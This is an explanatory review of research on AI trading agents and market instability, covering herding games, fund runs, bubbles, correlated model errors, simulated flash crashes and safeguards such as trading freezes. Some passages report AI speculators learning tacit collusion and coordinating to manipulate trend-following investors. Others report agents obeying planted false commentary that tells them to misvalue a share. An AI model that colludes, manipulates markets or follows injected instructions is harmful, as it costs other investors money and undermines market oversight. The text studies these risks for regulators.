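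Well-documented cases of ordering agents at different firms amplifying one another are hard to find. The closest evidence is the month-end rush of orders that Lee and colleagues described and the company accounts in which many firms amplify demand. This evidence is indirect, and it does not separate the decisions of programs from those of people.

Such cascades could go unnoticed, so this gap does not mean they are rare. Regulators can obtain trading records from an exchange, but firms' orders for goods are stored in thousands of private databases. A supplier could also mistake a surge caused by ordering agents for an ordinary rise in demand and have little reason to investigate. To identify such a surge, researchers would need the orders from several linked firms, the settings of the programs that placed them, and a record of when staff overrode the programs.

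### From factories to banks

A firm that cannot produce may be unable to repay its loans, which spreads the damage to the financial system. Tabachová, Diem and colleagues (2023), in *Estimating the impact of supply chain network contagion on financial stability*, combined Hungary's supply network with records of firms' bank loans. They simulated a firm's failure, calculated how much output other firms would lose, and adjusted those firms' accounts to see which would default. They then deducted the unpaid loans from the banks' equity, the capital that absorbs a bank's losses.

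The worst simulated failure of a single firm cost the banks about 16% of their equity, mostly through other firms' defaults. Across all the simulated failures, defaults that spread through the supply network raised the banks' expected losses to 4.3 times what they would have been without that spread. A bank that looked only at each borrower's own finances would therefore miss most of this risk.

In the 2024 version of the study, Tabachová and colleagues simulated a crisis that cost banks 6% of their equity. Emergency funding for selected firms that were sound but short of cash reduced the loss to 1%. The funding equaled 0.5% of bank equity, a tenth of the loss it prevented. In a real crisis, a government would have to identify which firms to fund while the failures were still spreading.

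A gradual shock can have a similar effect. *Combined climate stress testing of supply-chain networks and the financial system* (2025) simulated a charge on carbon emissions. At €45 a tonne, supply-chain effects raised banks' losses from 1.2% to 2.7% of their equity, and at €200 a tonne from 4.7% to 9.1%. According to the study, the losses at €45 a tonne were too small to threaten financial stability.

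Banks also lend to one another, so one bank's losses can become another's. Fialkowski, Diem and colleagues (2025), in *A data-driven econo-financial stress-testing framework*, found that this contagion between banks was 70% greater when failures could also spread through supply chains. Including loans between banks in the model raised the estimated risk that firms posed to the banking system by up to 28%. Complexity Science Hub's summary of the work, *Supply chain crises increase banks credit risks by 70*, has a misleading title, because the 70% applies only to the losses that banks pass to one another.

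These simulations follow losses from firms to banks and then between banks. For supply failures and financial losses to feed each other, weakened banks would also have to cut lending and cause more firms to fail, much as lenders' demands can force indebted funds to sell. The NotPetya attack offers some evidence of the opposite. Crosignani and colleagues found that affected customers borrowed more, mainly by drawing on credit their banks had already agreed to provide, and that this helped them survive the disruption. But the attack had done those banks little harm, and a bank that had just lost 16% of its equity might not be able to lend as much.

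## Whether AI traders copy one another: laboratory experiments, 2023–2026

Most of the trading programs in the crashes described so far followed rules that a programmer had written. Newer agents choose their own trades, either by learning from experience or by using a language model. If these agents copy one another's trades or chase price moves that other agents cause, they could raise a market's feedback gain.

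AI traders still seem to play a limited role in real markets. In June 2026, the Bank of England said that financial firms mostly used autonomous AI for lower-risk tasks. In October 2025, the company Nof1 gave six language models $10,000 each, a tiny sum by market standards, to trade in real markets without human help. Advice from AI is much more common. *Machine Spirits* (Saxena, Pangallo and colleagues, 2026) cites a Lloyds Banking Group survey in which 56% of UK adults had used AI in the past year to help manage their money. People who ask the same model about the same share could make the same trade, even if each places the order personally.

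Economists have few real trades by AI agents to study, so they have put the agents into games designed for people. In 2023, for example, Sophia Kazinnik had language models play bank customers deciding whether to withdraw their deposits. Later experiments simulated traders and fund investors.

### Learning from rewards and reasoning from text

A reinforcement-learning trader starts with no knowledge of the market and learns by trial and reward. In a simple version called Q-learning, the agent keeps a score for each action and updates it after every attempt:

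new score = (1 − α) × old score + α × latest reward

α is the learning rate. If α is 0.1, buying has a score of 10, and the next purchase loses 5, the score drops to 8.5. The agent usually takes the action with the highest score but sometimes picks one at random, in case it has misjudged the others. It may need hundreds of thousands of rounds to learn a game.

A language-model trader receives a written description of the market, recent prices and its own holdings, and replies with an order. It can trade sensibly in the first round because its training text included a lot about finance. It can also write down its reasons, which researchers can compare with its trades.

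### A herding game

Herding means copying others instead of acting on one's own information. The Federal Reserve working paper *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI* (Hansen and Lee, 2025) tested whether language models herd. It repeated a 2009 experiment in which the economists Marco Cipriani and Antonio Guarino studied 32 finance professionals in London.

In the game, an asset is worth either 0 or 100, with equal probability. Each trader can receive a private signal, either white (suggesting 100) or blue (suggesting 0), which is right 70% of the time. Eight traders take turns to buy one unit, sell one or do nothing, and everyone sees each trade. A computerised market maker starts the price at 50 and changes it after each trade.

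In the first version of the game, the market maker assumes that every trade reflects a private signal. One purchase raises the price to 70, and a second raises it to about 84. A trader with a blue signal should then value the asset at 70 and sell, while a trader with a white signal should value it at about 93 and buy. Copying earlier traders is never profitable because the price already includes what they knew.

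In the second version, the market maker thinks most trades are probably random, so two purchases raise the price only to about 58. The traders know that fewer trades are random than the market maker thinks. Even a trader with a blue signal should therefore value the asset at about 69, and can expect to profit by ignoring the signal and buying.

Hansen and Lee ran four sessions of eight simulated traders, 32 in all, with each of four language models: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Llama 3 70B and Nova Pro. These are the averages:

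| | Professionals | Language models |
|---|---|---|
| **Copying never pays** | | |
| Followed their own signal | 46% | 61% |
| Made the same trade whatever the signal | 19% | 9% |
| **Copying sometimes pays** | | |
| Followed their own signal | 51% | 97% |
| Made the same trade whatever the signal | 12% | 0% |

The language models did not herd in either version. When they ignored their signals in the first version, they always traded against the majority. Their written reasons suggest a simple mistake. In nearly two-thirds of cases, they worked out the asset's value from their own signal alone, which gives 70 for white and 30 for blue. At a price of 84, an agent that reasons this way sells whichever signal it receives.

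The agents avoided herding because they ignored what other traders knew. The same mistake cost them money in the second version, where herding was the best choice in 37% of their decisions, so it would be misleading to call them more rational than the professionals in every respect.

Hansen and Lee then changed the prompt to tell the agents when following the herd was optimal. In the second version of the game, the agents herded in 47% of their decisions, and their average expected profit rose from 3.8 to 15 units of the game's currency. Nova Pro still never herded, while Claude 3.5 and Llama 3 did so in 75% of their decisions. Herding was the best choice in 82% of decisions, far more often than before, probably because copied trades made the trading history more one-sided.

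A firm that tunes its agents for profit could therefore remove their reluctance to herd. But the new prompt included the answer as well as a request for higher profits, and no firm would have that answer in a real market.

The agents' behaviour also depended on irrelevant details. When Hansen and Lee used red for good news and green for bad, Claude 3.5 traded the wrong way in every decision, while the newer Claude 3.7 was hardly affected. In a market full of Claude 3.5 agents, all would have made the same mistake without copying one another.

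The results also may not carry over fully to an unfamiliar market. The prompt named the university laboratory behind the original experiment, which might have helped the models recognise a published study.

### When to leave a fund

*Ex Machina*, a European Central Bank working paper by Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues, compared Q-learning agents with language-model agents in a game that models a run on a fund. Other traders' decisions matter in a run because they change what is left for everybody else, rather than because they reveal information, as in Hansen and Lee's game.

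Fifty investors each hold one share in a fund, and 30 of them must decide whether to take out 1 unit of money now or stay. The fund has to sell assets at a loss to pay those who leave, so each departure reduces the payment to those who stay. If *W* other investors leave, staying pays

2θ × (50 − 1.25*W*) / (50 − *W*),

where θ, between 0 and 1, measures how well the fund's investments are doing. With θ at 0.6, the payments are:

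| Other investors who leave | Payment for staying | Payment for leaving |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.20 | 1 |
| 10 | 1.13 | 1 |
| 20 | 1.00 | 1 |
| 29 | 0.79 | 1 |

An investor should stay if fewer than 20 others leave, and leave if more than 20 do. If θ is below 0.5, leaving is always better, and if it is above about 0.77, staying is always better. Between those values, everyone staying and everyone leaving are both stable outcomes, and theory alone does not determine which will happen.

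After 500,000 rounds of training, the Q-learning agents all left when θ was below about 0.56 and all stayed when it was higher. The language-model agents, which used DeepSeek's R1, split between staying and leaving when θ was in the middle range. All 30 had the same prompt, and Anand and colleagues had set the model to be as predictable as possible, yet its written reasoning varied. Some agents stayed because they assumed that the others would choose the outcome that was best for everyone. Others left because they assumed that the rest would play safe or were equally likely to stay or leave.

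The results changed when the fund could default. In this version, θ is the probability that the fund pays out, and investors who stay get nothing if it doesn't. The average payment for staying is the same as before, so an investor who cares only about the average should make the same choice. The language-model agents made the same choice because they calculated the average. The Q-learning agents left at values of θ up to roughly 0.85, well above the point where staying is always better.

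The updating formula explains why. Suppose θ is 0.8 and an agent has correctly learned that staying pays 1.6 on average. With a learning rate of 0.1, five defaults in a row lower the score for staying to 1.44, 1.30, 1.17, 1.05 and then 0.94. Leaving scores 1, so the agent now leaves. The chance of five defaults in any given five rounds is only about one in 3,000, but over a long training run such a streak is almost certain.

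Once the agent prefers to leave, it sees the good results of staying only when it stays at random, which happens less often as training goes on. Psychologists and economists call this the hot stove effect, after Mark Twain's cat, which burned itself on a hot stove lid and then avoided cold ones too. A default also hits everyone who stayed, so many agents lower their scores for staying at once. As they leave, staying becomes less profitable for the rest. The agents run together because they have had the same bad results, without copying one another.

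Slower learning only delayed this in the simulations. Smaller losses helped more. When a default left investors with 0.75 instead of nothing and the average payment stayed the same, the point at which the agents switched to staying fell by about 20 percentage points.

Giving the language-model agents less precise information improved their coordination. Anand and colleagues hid the true value of θ and gave each agent its own slightly inaccurate estimate. In one group of 30, every agent reasoned that the others would leave if their estimates fell below some threshold. Sixteen left and 14 stayed only because their estimates differed. Overall, the results closely matched the theory.

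Anand and colleagues argue that the agents' earlier disagreements show they weren't just repeating a known solution. That argument is weaker for the version with private estimates, where some agents recognised the game as a standard one from economic theory. The study also used only one language model. Still, the results give regulators a reason to ask what kind of AI a fund uses, because in this game Q-learning agents were prone to unnecessary runs, while it was hard to predict how many language-model agents would leave.

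### Why some AI markets form bubbles

A bubble can form without herding in Hansen and Lee's sense if agents watch only the price and buy because it has been rising. The results of experiments on such trend following seem to conflict.

*LLM Trading* (Henning, Ojha and colleagues, 2025) used a market that often produces bubbles when people trade in it. Each trader starts with 100 units of cash and four shares. Each period, cash earns 5% interest and a share pays a dividend of 0.4 or 1.0, with equal probability. A share is worth 14 because its average dividend, 0.7, equals the interest on 14 units of cash, and the experimenters buy back all shares for 14 at the end. Paying more than 14 makes sense only if somebody else will soon pay even more.

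In each period, the traders submit orders, and a single auction sets the price at which the most shares change hands. Henning and colleagues ran three markets with each of six models, using 20 copies of one model per market. On average, the price stayed within about one unit of 14 in the Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o markets and was four or five units off in the GPT-3.5 and Grok-2 markets. In 19 markets of human traders, the average price was typically about 21 units from 14. Henning and colleagues concluded that language models form only muted bubbles.

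Ouyang and Sui (2026), in *Dissecting AI Trading*, ran nearly the same market with 14 models and found that some formed large bubbles. Two models appear in both studies:

| Typical distance of the price from 14 | 2025 experiment | 2026 experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.7 | 4.3 |
| GPT-4o | 0.9 | 5.3 |

Ouyang and Sui's prompt stated that a share was worth exactly 14 at all times. Henning and colleagues left the agents to work this out, but warned them several times that anyone who paid more than 14 near the end might lose money. Those warnings may have worked better than stating the value. Ouyang and Sui's prompt also listed only the last three periods' prices, which might have drawn attention to the latest trend.

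The market rules also differed slightly. Henning and colleagues' market lasted 30 periods instead of 20, and traders could not submit orders more than 20% above or below the last price. Ouyang and Sui's prompt set no such limit. Neither study changed these features one at a time, so it isn't clear which mattered most.

Ouyang and Sui found direct evidence that prompt wording can affect prices. They added instructions to every agent's prompt and compared what appear to be average prices. The price was about 17 without extra instructions, 22 when the instructions encouraged agents to chase trends, and 15 when they told agents to pay less attention to trends and more to the share's value. Ouyang and Sui suggest that regulators could require stabilising instructions in trading agents' prompts. Such a rule would be hard to enforce if ignoring the instructions were profitable, and it would not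 affect agents that learn from rewards instead of prompts.

The choice of model made an even larger difference. In Ouyang and Sui's market, the price typically deviated by more than 10 units with Llama 3.1 70B but by only about 0.2 with its successor, Llama 3.3 70B. A general claim about whether language models form bubbles therefore depends heavily on which models the researchers picked.

Saxena and colleagues found a similar spread with 15 models in a different market. Six agents forecast the next price of an asset worth 60, and their forecasts set the current price:

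price = (average forecast + 3) / 1.05

The price is 60 when every agent forecasts 60, and each one-unit rise in the average forecast raises it by 0.95. Forecasts are therefore nearly self-fulfilling, and if everyone forecasts 70, the price is 69.5. If the agents forecast the last price they saw, the feedback gain is 0.95 and the price drifts back towards 60. If they expect a rise to continue strongly enough, the gain exceeds 1 and a bubble grows. Agents don't need cash to push up the price, which can approach 1,000, the highest forecast the rules allow. This partly explains why bubbles here were so much larger than in the auction markets.

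Four models formed a bubble in every run, and a fifth, Qwen3-32B, did so in 40% of runs. Human players had formed bubbles in five of six groups. Three models, including GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 3 Flash, kept the price at or very close to 60. More capable models were not always less prone to bubbles. Qwen3-14B formed them when Saxena and colleagues let it reason at length, but not when they turned extended reasoning off. Weaker models seemed unable to extrapolate a trend aggressively, while some of the strongest calculated the asset's value and stuck to it.

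All three calm models also showed some knowledge of the original experiment or its results when Saxena and colleagues asked. That knowledge might have contributed to their calm trading, but it cannot fully explain it, because OpenAI's o3 also recognised the experiment and still formed a bubble every time.

### One calm agent among trend followers

A model that doesn't form bubbles when trading with copies of itself may behave differently when trading with other models. Saxena and colleagues put six different models in one market and ran it 50 times. Only two of the six formed bubbles when trading only with copies of themselves, but about half of the mixed markets had a bubble. In some runs, the price stayed stable for 25 periods before a bubble began. At that rate, an experiment with only three markets would produce no bubbles about one time in eight. Henning and colleagues ran three mixed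 markets and saw one bubble.

Saxena and colleagues then placed a single Gemini 3 Flash agent among five trend-following Qwen3-14B agents. The Gemini agent first forecast a price of 60, lost earnings as the price rose, and switched to predicting what the others would forecast. It earned about 536 points per period, compared with 388 for the Qwen agents, and the bubbles became shorter and steeper. GPT-5 Mini also switched to following the trend, but more cautiously. It earned 320 points and slowed the bubbles.

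This behaviour is closer to real copying than anything in Hansen and Lee's main experiment. It was also a sensible response to the rules, because the game rewards accurate forecasts and an agent that keeps predicting the asset's true value forecasts poorly during a bubble. Testing each model separately before it trades would not reveal this behaviour.

### Collusion without an agreement

AI traders might also coordinate to make money from everyone else. The finance professors Winston Dou and Itay Goldstein, with Yan Ji, simulated informed speculators that used reinforcement learning. According to Hansen and Lee's summary, these programs learn to collude without communicating, and earn more than they would if they competed.

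In a hypothetical example, two speculators know that a share priced at $100 is worth $110, and the price rises by $1 for every 100 shares they buy. For simplicity, each pays the final price for all its shares.

| Shares bought by each | Final price | Profit for each |
|---|---|---|
| 333 (competing) | $106.67 | $1,111 |
| 250 (colluding) | $105.00 | $1,250 |

When both programs buy less, each makes more, and the price reflects less of their information. But either could cheat by buying more. If one buys 375 shares while the other buys 250, the first makes $1,406 and the second $938. Collusion can last if each program learns that a large order now leads to large orders from its rival later.

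It can also come from flawed learning. If an agent tries a large order at a bad moment, it may score large orders too low and rarely try them again, much as the Q-learning investors gave up on staying in the fund. Anand and colleagues compare those investors' mistakes with what Dou and his co-authors call "algorithmic stupidity", but the speculators profit from deviating from standard theory, while the fund investors lose.

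This kind of collusion doesn't necessarily cause crashes, since colluding speculators trade less. A greater danger, described in more recent work by Dou and Goldstein, is that informed AI speculators could coordinate to manipulate trend followers, also called positive-feedback investors (Knowledge at Wharton, *How AI Planning Could Create Financial Market Fragility*, 2026).

To do this, an agent has to choose a trade for its effect on later prices. Suppose the price starts at a fair value of $100 and moves by $1 for every 1,000 shares bought or sold. The speculators buy 1,000 shares at an average of $100.50. Trend followers see the price reach $101 and buy 2,000 shares, which lifts it to $103. The speculators then sell their 1,000 shares at an average of $102.50 and make $2,000. The trend followers are left with shares that cost them $102 on average, and the price has just started to fall.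 If they sell in response, their sales push it down further.

Without trend followers, the speculators would have sold at the same average price they paid and made no profit. The strategy therefore depends on other investors who follow predictable rules. The Gemini agent in Saxena and colleagues' experiment similarly predicted the Qwen agents' forecasts on a small scale, but its only task was to forecast accurately, and it had no shares to sell.

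### From choices to prices

These experiments are useful for showing how a change in the prompt, the model or the rules affects an agent's choices. But a market's feedback gain also depends on how much the agents own and how far each sale moves the price. Agents that behave as they did in the laboratory could therefore cause a brief dip in one market and a crash in another.

The games leave out most of what made real crashes severe. Hansen and Lee's market maker always trades at the price given by its formula, so sellers can always find a buyer. In the auction markets, nobody can borrow, which rules out margin calls and most other forced selling. Each round also stays open until every agent has submitted an order, so faster agents have no advantage.

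Hansen and Lee's game also gives every trader a separate signal. The signals are independent given the asset's true value, so agents that follow their own signals bring varied information to the market. Real agents built on the same model may all read the same news report and interpret it the same way. An agent could then score perfectly on the herding test, by relying only on its own reading of the news, and still sell at the same moment as thousands of others.

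## Crashes in simulated markets of language-model traders

Researchers have put language-model agents into simulated markets, where the agents' own trades move the price, to find out when simultaneous selling by the agents would cause a crash. Pham and colleagues instead simulated a bitcoin market with rule-based traders, and used a language model only to choose the traders' settings before the simulation.

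Lopez-Lira (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Trade?*, built a market with a working order book and gave eight agents roles such as market maker or speculator. The share was worth $28. When trading began at $14, the price rose towards $28 within 15 rounds, but when trading began at $56, the price stayed far above $28. Two agents were told to be optimistic and none to be pessimistic, which may explain some of the difference. The agents kept to their assigned strategies even when they were losing money. All eight used GPT-4o, so the experiment could not show how similar different models are.

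### Errors that do not average out

If agents make unrelated mistakes, one agent's needless sale tends to offset another's needless purchase. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (Ross, So and colleagues, 2026) calculates how much of this offsetting is lost when the mistakes are related.

The analysis splits each trade into two parts. The first responds to the gap between the share's price and its value, such as buying a share worth $120 when it sells for $100. The second, called the agent's error here, covers everything else that affects the trade, including recent trends, news and the agent's remaining cash. This error can include sensible reactions.

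Suppose each of *N* agents has an error with variance σ², and any two errors have a correlation of ρ. The variance of the total is the sum of *N* variances of σ² and *N*(*N* − 1) covariances of ρσ². Dividing by *N*² gives the variance of the average error:

[*N*σ² + *N*(*N* − 1)ρσ²] / *N*² = (1 − ρ)σ² / *N* + ρσ².

The first term shrinks as agents join the market. The second, ρσ², does not contain *N*, so it sets a floor that no number of agents can lower. Ross and colleagues estimated σ² at 0.021 and the floor at 0.010, which implies a ρ of about 0.48:

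| Number of agents | Variance of average error | Variance if errors were unrelated |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0210 | 0.0210 |
| 10 | 0.0111 | 0.0021 |
| 1,000 | 0.0100 | 0.00002 |

Going from ten agents to 1,000 hardly helps their errors average out, because any number of these agents does no better than about two unrelated ones.

To estimate the correlation, Ross and colleagues gave seven models 64 trading scenarios with different prices, trends, volatility and analysts' opinions. They averaged five answers per scenario, removed the part explained by the gap between price and value, and compared the remaining errors for each of the 21 pairs of models. The errors were more similar when both models scored higher on general tests of ability. Ability and a shared developer together explained about half of the variation in similarity between pairs, but a shared developer had no clear effect of its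 own.

The 21 pairs provide less evidence than 21 independent measurements would, because each model appears in six of them. One unusual model can therefore affect more than a quarter of the data, and the paper's significance tests do not appear to allow for this. The result about developers is even less certain, because the appendix lists eight models, two from each of four companies, and any seven of them include only three pairs from the same company.

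Larger studies support a link between models' ability and how similar their errors are. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined multiple-choice answers from 71 models on one leaderboard and 349 on another. On the first, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. More accurate models shared more errors on both leaderboards, but so did models from the same company. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that errors became more alike as models improved, and that harder questions explained little of the trend. Both studies examined test answers, so they support the general pattern but don't show that the models would make the same trades.

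Better models could make more similar errors without raising the floor, because those errors may also be smaller. If ρ rose from 0.48 to 0.8 while σ² fell from 0.021 to 0.010, the floor would drop from 0.010 to 0.008. Ross and colleagues acknowledge that the result depends on which change is larger. However, they report one floor for the whole group of models, so it is unclear whether the floor rises with ability.

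### Sound information and false commentary

Ross and colleagues then let agents trade in simulated markets, each with copies of one model and noise traders, who bought and sold at random. The share's value jumped from 100 to 120 and later fell to 90, and the agents saw a slightly inaccurate estimate of it.

The price followed the share's value more closely as agents replaced noise traders. When agents made up the whole market, the average pricing error was about 1.3 with Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, 1.7 with Claude Haiku 4.5 and 2.1 with Claude Sonnet 4.6. Sonnet scored highest of the three on general ability, but it traded the most cautiously, so it corrected the price more slowly. Noise traders are a weak baseline because they trade without any information about the share's value.

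In another experiment, every agent read eight comments about the market in each round. Generic comments did little harm. But when all eight claimed that the estimate of the stock's value was 25–30% too high, the price error grew as agents made up more of the market. With no noise traders left, the error was five to seven times as large as in a market of noise traders alone. Only 42% of Sonnet's orders pushed the price towards the true value, compared with 100% when the comments were generic.

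The false comments also included an instruction to trade on the lower estimate, and this instruction largely determined the outcome. If a share is worth 100 and every agent follows the instruction to value it at 72.5, the price should settle near 72.5, however capable the agents are. Researchers could separate correlation from obedience by telling some agents that the estimate was too high and others that it was too low. Ross and colleagues also ran each version only three times, and each version of the earlier market experiment five times.

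No experiment tested the whole argument that more capable models make more similar errors and that these similar errors make a market less stable. The correlation study compared different models, while each simulated market used copies of a single model.

The price in these markets also depended on the average order rather than the total. Adding agents therefore did not increase selling pressure, and a large number of shares going on sale at once could not by itself cause a crash.

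### How 200 agents crash a market

Wang and Saxena (2026), in *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, measured how three language models trade, then simulated markets with up to 800 agents that traded as those models did. In the simulated markets, the price depended on the agents' total trades.

GPT-5.6 Luna, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash each received 108 descriptions of a market, three times over, and decided what to do with 300 shares. Half of the descriptions included a false, unsourced headline saying that the SEC was investigating the company's accounts. Luna sold in 77% of these cases and the other two models in all of them, almost always selling everything.

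The models differed more when there was no headline. In that case Luna never traded, DeepSeek often sold after a large fall if it was already losing money, and Gemini sometimes bought after a fall and sometimes sold. Alarming reports did not always make the models sell. Luna usually held its shares after reading the 2013 Associated Press tweet, saying that the report needed confirmation.

The simulated market trades one share, worth $100 throughout, for an hour. It follows these rules:

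1. For every dollar the price is below $100, value traders buy 80 shares a second. They sell at the same rate when the price is above $100.
2. Each share sold, after subtracting purchases, lowers the price by $0.0004. After a volatile minute, it can lower the price by up to five times as much. The price also moves slightly at random.
3. Each agent decides once every 240 seconds, which is how long TradingAgents, a published trading system, took to make a decision. The agents act at different moments within this cycle, so their orders arrive over four minutes.
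4. An agent that sells puts its whole position into one order.

Wang and Saxena counted a fall of at least 5% below $100 as a flash crash. The rules make it possible to estimate how many agents would cause one. The price stops falling when value traders buy as many shares as the agents sell, so the fall in dollars should be roughly the number of shares sold per second divided by 80. The table compares this estimate with the results for DeepSeek agents after the false headline:

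| Agents | Shares sold per second, if all sell | Estimated fall | Runs with a flash crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 125 | 1.6% | 2% |
| 150 | 188 | 2.3% | 30% |
| 200 | 250 | 3.1% | 92% |
| 300 | 375 | 4.7% | 100% |

The market crashed more easily than the estimate suggests because selling made it less liquid. One agent's sell order lowers the price by $0.12 in a calm market but by up to $0.60 after a volatile minute, so a few orders close together can push the fall past 5%. When Wang and Saxena kept liquidity constant, 200 agents caused no crashes, but 400 still caused a crash in every run.

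The speed of selling mattered as much as the number of shares sold. The 200 agents owned 60,000 shares, worth $6 million. In a market without agents, a program that sold twice as many shares over ten minutes lowered the price by only 2.6%.

The headline crash is mainly a common-cause failure, since most of the agents would have sold even if the others had done nothing. Wang and Saxena tested amplification separately by adding a large seller that disposed of 220,000 shares in five minutes. By itself, this seller lowered the price by 9.2%, about as much as the Dow fell in 2010. DeepSeek agents saw the price fall, sold their own shares and made the crash deeper:

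| DeepSeek agents | Deepest fall |
|---|---|
| 0 | 9.2% |
| 200 | 13.8% |
| 400 | 17.3% |
| 800 | 23.7% |

An increase in the fall from 9.2% to 17.3% corresponds to a feedback gain *g* of about 0.47 under the formula *s* / (1 − *g*). The owners of the 400 agents finished 6.9% worse off than if they had kept their shares. With 400 Gemini agents, the fall was only 10.8% because some of them bought. Luna agents had no effect.

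The simulation used recorded answers instead of asking the models each time, with only nine answers from each model for each market situation. When Wang and Saxena resampled those answers, the fall with 400 DeepSeek agents usually stayed between 15.8% and 18.1%. Some other results were much less certain: 300 DeepSeek agents turned the smaller sale of 120,000 shares into a flash crash in anywhere from 40% to 100% of runs. The main result held in a live test in which Luna made each agent's decisions for the next ten minutes. With 200 agents, the market crashed in nine of ten runs, the same as with recorded answers.

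### Speed, timing and variety

Wang and Saxena then changed one feature at a time. These are the results with DeepSeek agents, except where the models are mixed:

| Change | Headline crashes with 200 agents | Headline crashes with 400 agents | Large seller, no agents | Large seller, 400 agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93% | 100% | 9.2% | 17.3% |
| Decisions every 60 seconds | 100% | 100% | 9.2% | 35.9% |
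| Cycles from 60 to 600 seconds | 0% | 13% | 9.2% | 13.3% |
| Three models mixed | 92% | 100% | 9.2% | 12.8% |
| Five types of investor | 4% | 100% | 9.2% | 14.1% |
| Half as much buying by value traders | 100% | 100% | 18.4% | 31.6% |
| Twice as much buying by value traders | 0% | 100% | 4.6% | 8.6% |

(The first two columns of results show the share of runs with a flash crash, and the last two show the average deepest fall. The first row's 93% differs slightly from the earlier 92% because it comes from fewer runs.)

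Faster decisions made the crash worse. With a 60-second cycle, agents sold while the large seller was still active, and value traders had less time to buy between waves of sales. A firm might reasonably want its own agent to react faster, but it gains nothing if every other agent speeds up too.

Varying the timing helped much more. When agents' cycles ranged from one minute to ten, their sales after the headline spread over a longer period, and 400 agents crashed the market in only 13% of runs. But 600 agents still crashed it in 97%. Splitting each sale into four orders similarly prevented all crashes with 200 agents but none with 400 or more.

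Mixing the three models did little to prevent crashes triggered by a headline, because all three tended to sell in response. It helped more when the large seller started the crash, because a third of the agents followed Luna's policy and ignored the falling price. The benefit of mixing models therefore depends on whether they respond differently to the event that starts the crash.

Giving agents different instructions also had mixed effects. Wang and Saxena told some to act as long-term savers or value investors, and these agents were more likely to keep their shares after the headline. They told others to follow trends. With these instructions, Luna agents, which had previously ignored falling prices, deepened the large seller's crash from 9.2% to 12.7%.

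Deeper markets could withstand more agents, roughly in proportion to their depth. In markets two, five and ten times as deep, 300 agents per unit of depth caused crashes in at least 96% of runs. In the market five times as deep, that meant 1,500 agents, which Wang and Saxena note is about 1% of the agentic trading accounts that Robinhood, a US broker, reported in September 2026. Those 1,500 accounts would all have to hold the same share, with an average position of about $30,000, and react to the news within a few minutes. These conditions make the comparison less alarming, although many investors do own the same popular shares.

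### Stopping agents without selling their shares

Wang and Saxena reviewed 15 published trading-agent designs and found that none could halt trading without first querying a language model, so they tested safeguards that work outside the model.

The first was a rule-based freeze, which blocked agents' orders for ten minutes after an unusually sharp fall within a minute. The second was a loss limit, which stopped an agent from trading once it had lost 3% of a full position, but left it holding its shares. It also capped each position at 300 shares. The third allowed agents to act on a headline only if a second source confirmed it. These are the average deepest falls with 400 DeepSeek agents:

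| Safeguard | False headline | Sale of 120,000 shares | Sale of 220,000 shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| No agents in the market | 0.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |
| Agents, no safeguards | 9.6% | 6.7% | 17.3% |
| Freeze | 1.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |
| Loss limit | 3.6% | 3.3% | 9.2% |
| Second source | 0.1% | 6.7% | 17.3% |
| Freeze and loss limit | 1.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |
| Exchange's trading pause | 8.2% | 6.7% | 12.9% |

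The freeze worked against all three shocks. The loss limit took effect more slowly after the headline, because agents could sell before they had lost 3%, and the market still crashed in 6% of runs. Checking a second source could not help when agents were reacting to the price. The check also had to be reliable, because when it failed for half of 400 agents, the headline crashed the market in 88% of runs.

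The freeze succeeds partly because the agents are the only participants in the simulated market that sell in response to falling prices, so blocking their orders leaves the market much as it would be without them. In a real market, a freeze could also block buyers. Trading firms' automatic pauses removed bids during the 2010 crash, and Gemini agents in the simulation sometimes bought after the price fell. With the freeze and loss limit in place, Gemini agents traded less than half as much in a calm hour.

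The freeze also caused false alarms. Under the simulation's rules, a fall of about 15 cents, little more than the effect of one agent's sale, was probably enough to start it. In an average calm hour, it stopped Gemini agents 2.4 times and DeepSeek agents 0.6 times. Sudden jumps are also common in real share prices, so a freeze this sensitive might start several times on an ordinary day in a real market. Raising the threshold in the simulation reduced false alarms and still stopped most of the amplification.

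Wang and Saxena reduced the share's true value by 8% to test whether a freeze would hurt investors by leaving them holding the share after genuine bad news. Without safeguards, agents sold so heavily that the price fell about 10% below its new value, and their owners did worse than investors who held on. With the freeze and loss limit, the price stayed close to the new value. This result may not apply to a company whose value keeps falling, because an investor who cannot sell may then lose much more.

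Stop-loss orders, which sell an agent's shares after a loss, had the opposite effect from limits that only stopped the agent from trading. With the same 3% threshold, they caused the share price to fall by more than half after 400 of 450 shocks, because each round of sales triggered another. The freeze did not help because stop-loss sales bypassed it.

The size of these collapses depends heavily on the simulation's pricing rule. If 400 agents sell their 120,000 shares at once, the rule lowers the price by $48 even when liquidity is normal. In a real market, bargain hunters might buy a sound company's shares long before the price had halved. But forced liquidations and portfolio insurance produce the same feedback, which is good reason to expect stop-loss sales to deepen a crash.

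Wang and Saxena also tested the trading pause that US exchanges use for large companies' shares, which compares the current price with a recent average. It was never triggered in 300 main runs with 200 or 400 agents, because the orders arrived over four minutes and pulled the average down along with the price. When the large seller caused a faster fall, trading paused about twice per run. The pauses limited the fall with 400 DeepSeek agents to 12.9% but did not prevent the agents from making the crash worse.

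### What the simulated market leaves out

Wang and Saxena's market is more resilient than a real one in one important respect, because its value traders know that a share is worth $100, never run out of money and keep buying throughout a crash. In real crashes, buyers often hold back. The market also has only one stock, so selling cannot spread to others, and no agent borrows money.

Other simplifications probably make crashes more likely. Every agent owns the same share and decides from a short description, without trying to confirm the headline. An agent that sells usually sells everything. Real investors own different shares, and their agents might sell only part of a holding or wait for a better price. Wang and Saxena acknowledge that the number of agents needed for a crash applies to a thinly traded share, and suggest fitting a more detailed simulation to a real share's order book.

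Neither Ross and colleagues nor Wang and Saxena directly compared language-model agents with ordinary investment programs. One team compared them with noise traders, and the other with a market that had no agents. The stop-loss test suggests that a group of rule-based programs might cause equally deep crashes, so these experiments cannot show whether language models would make today's automated markets less stable.

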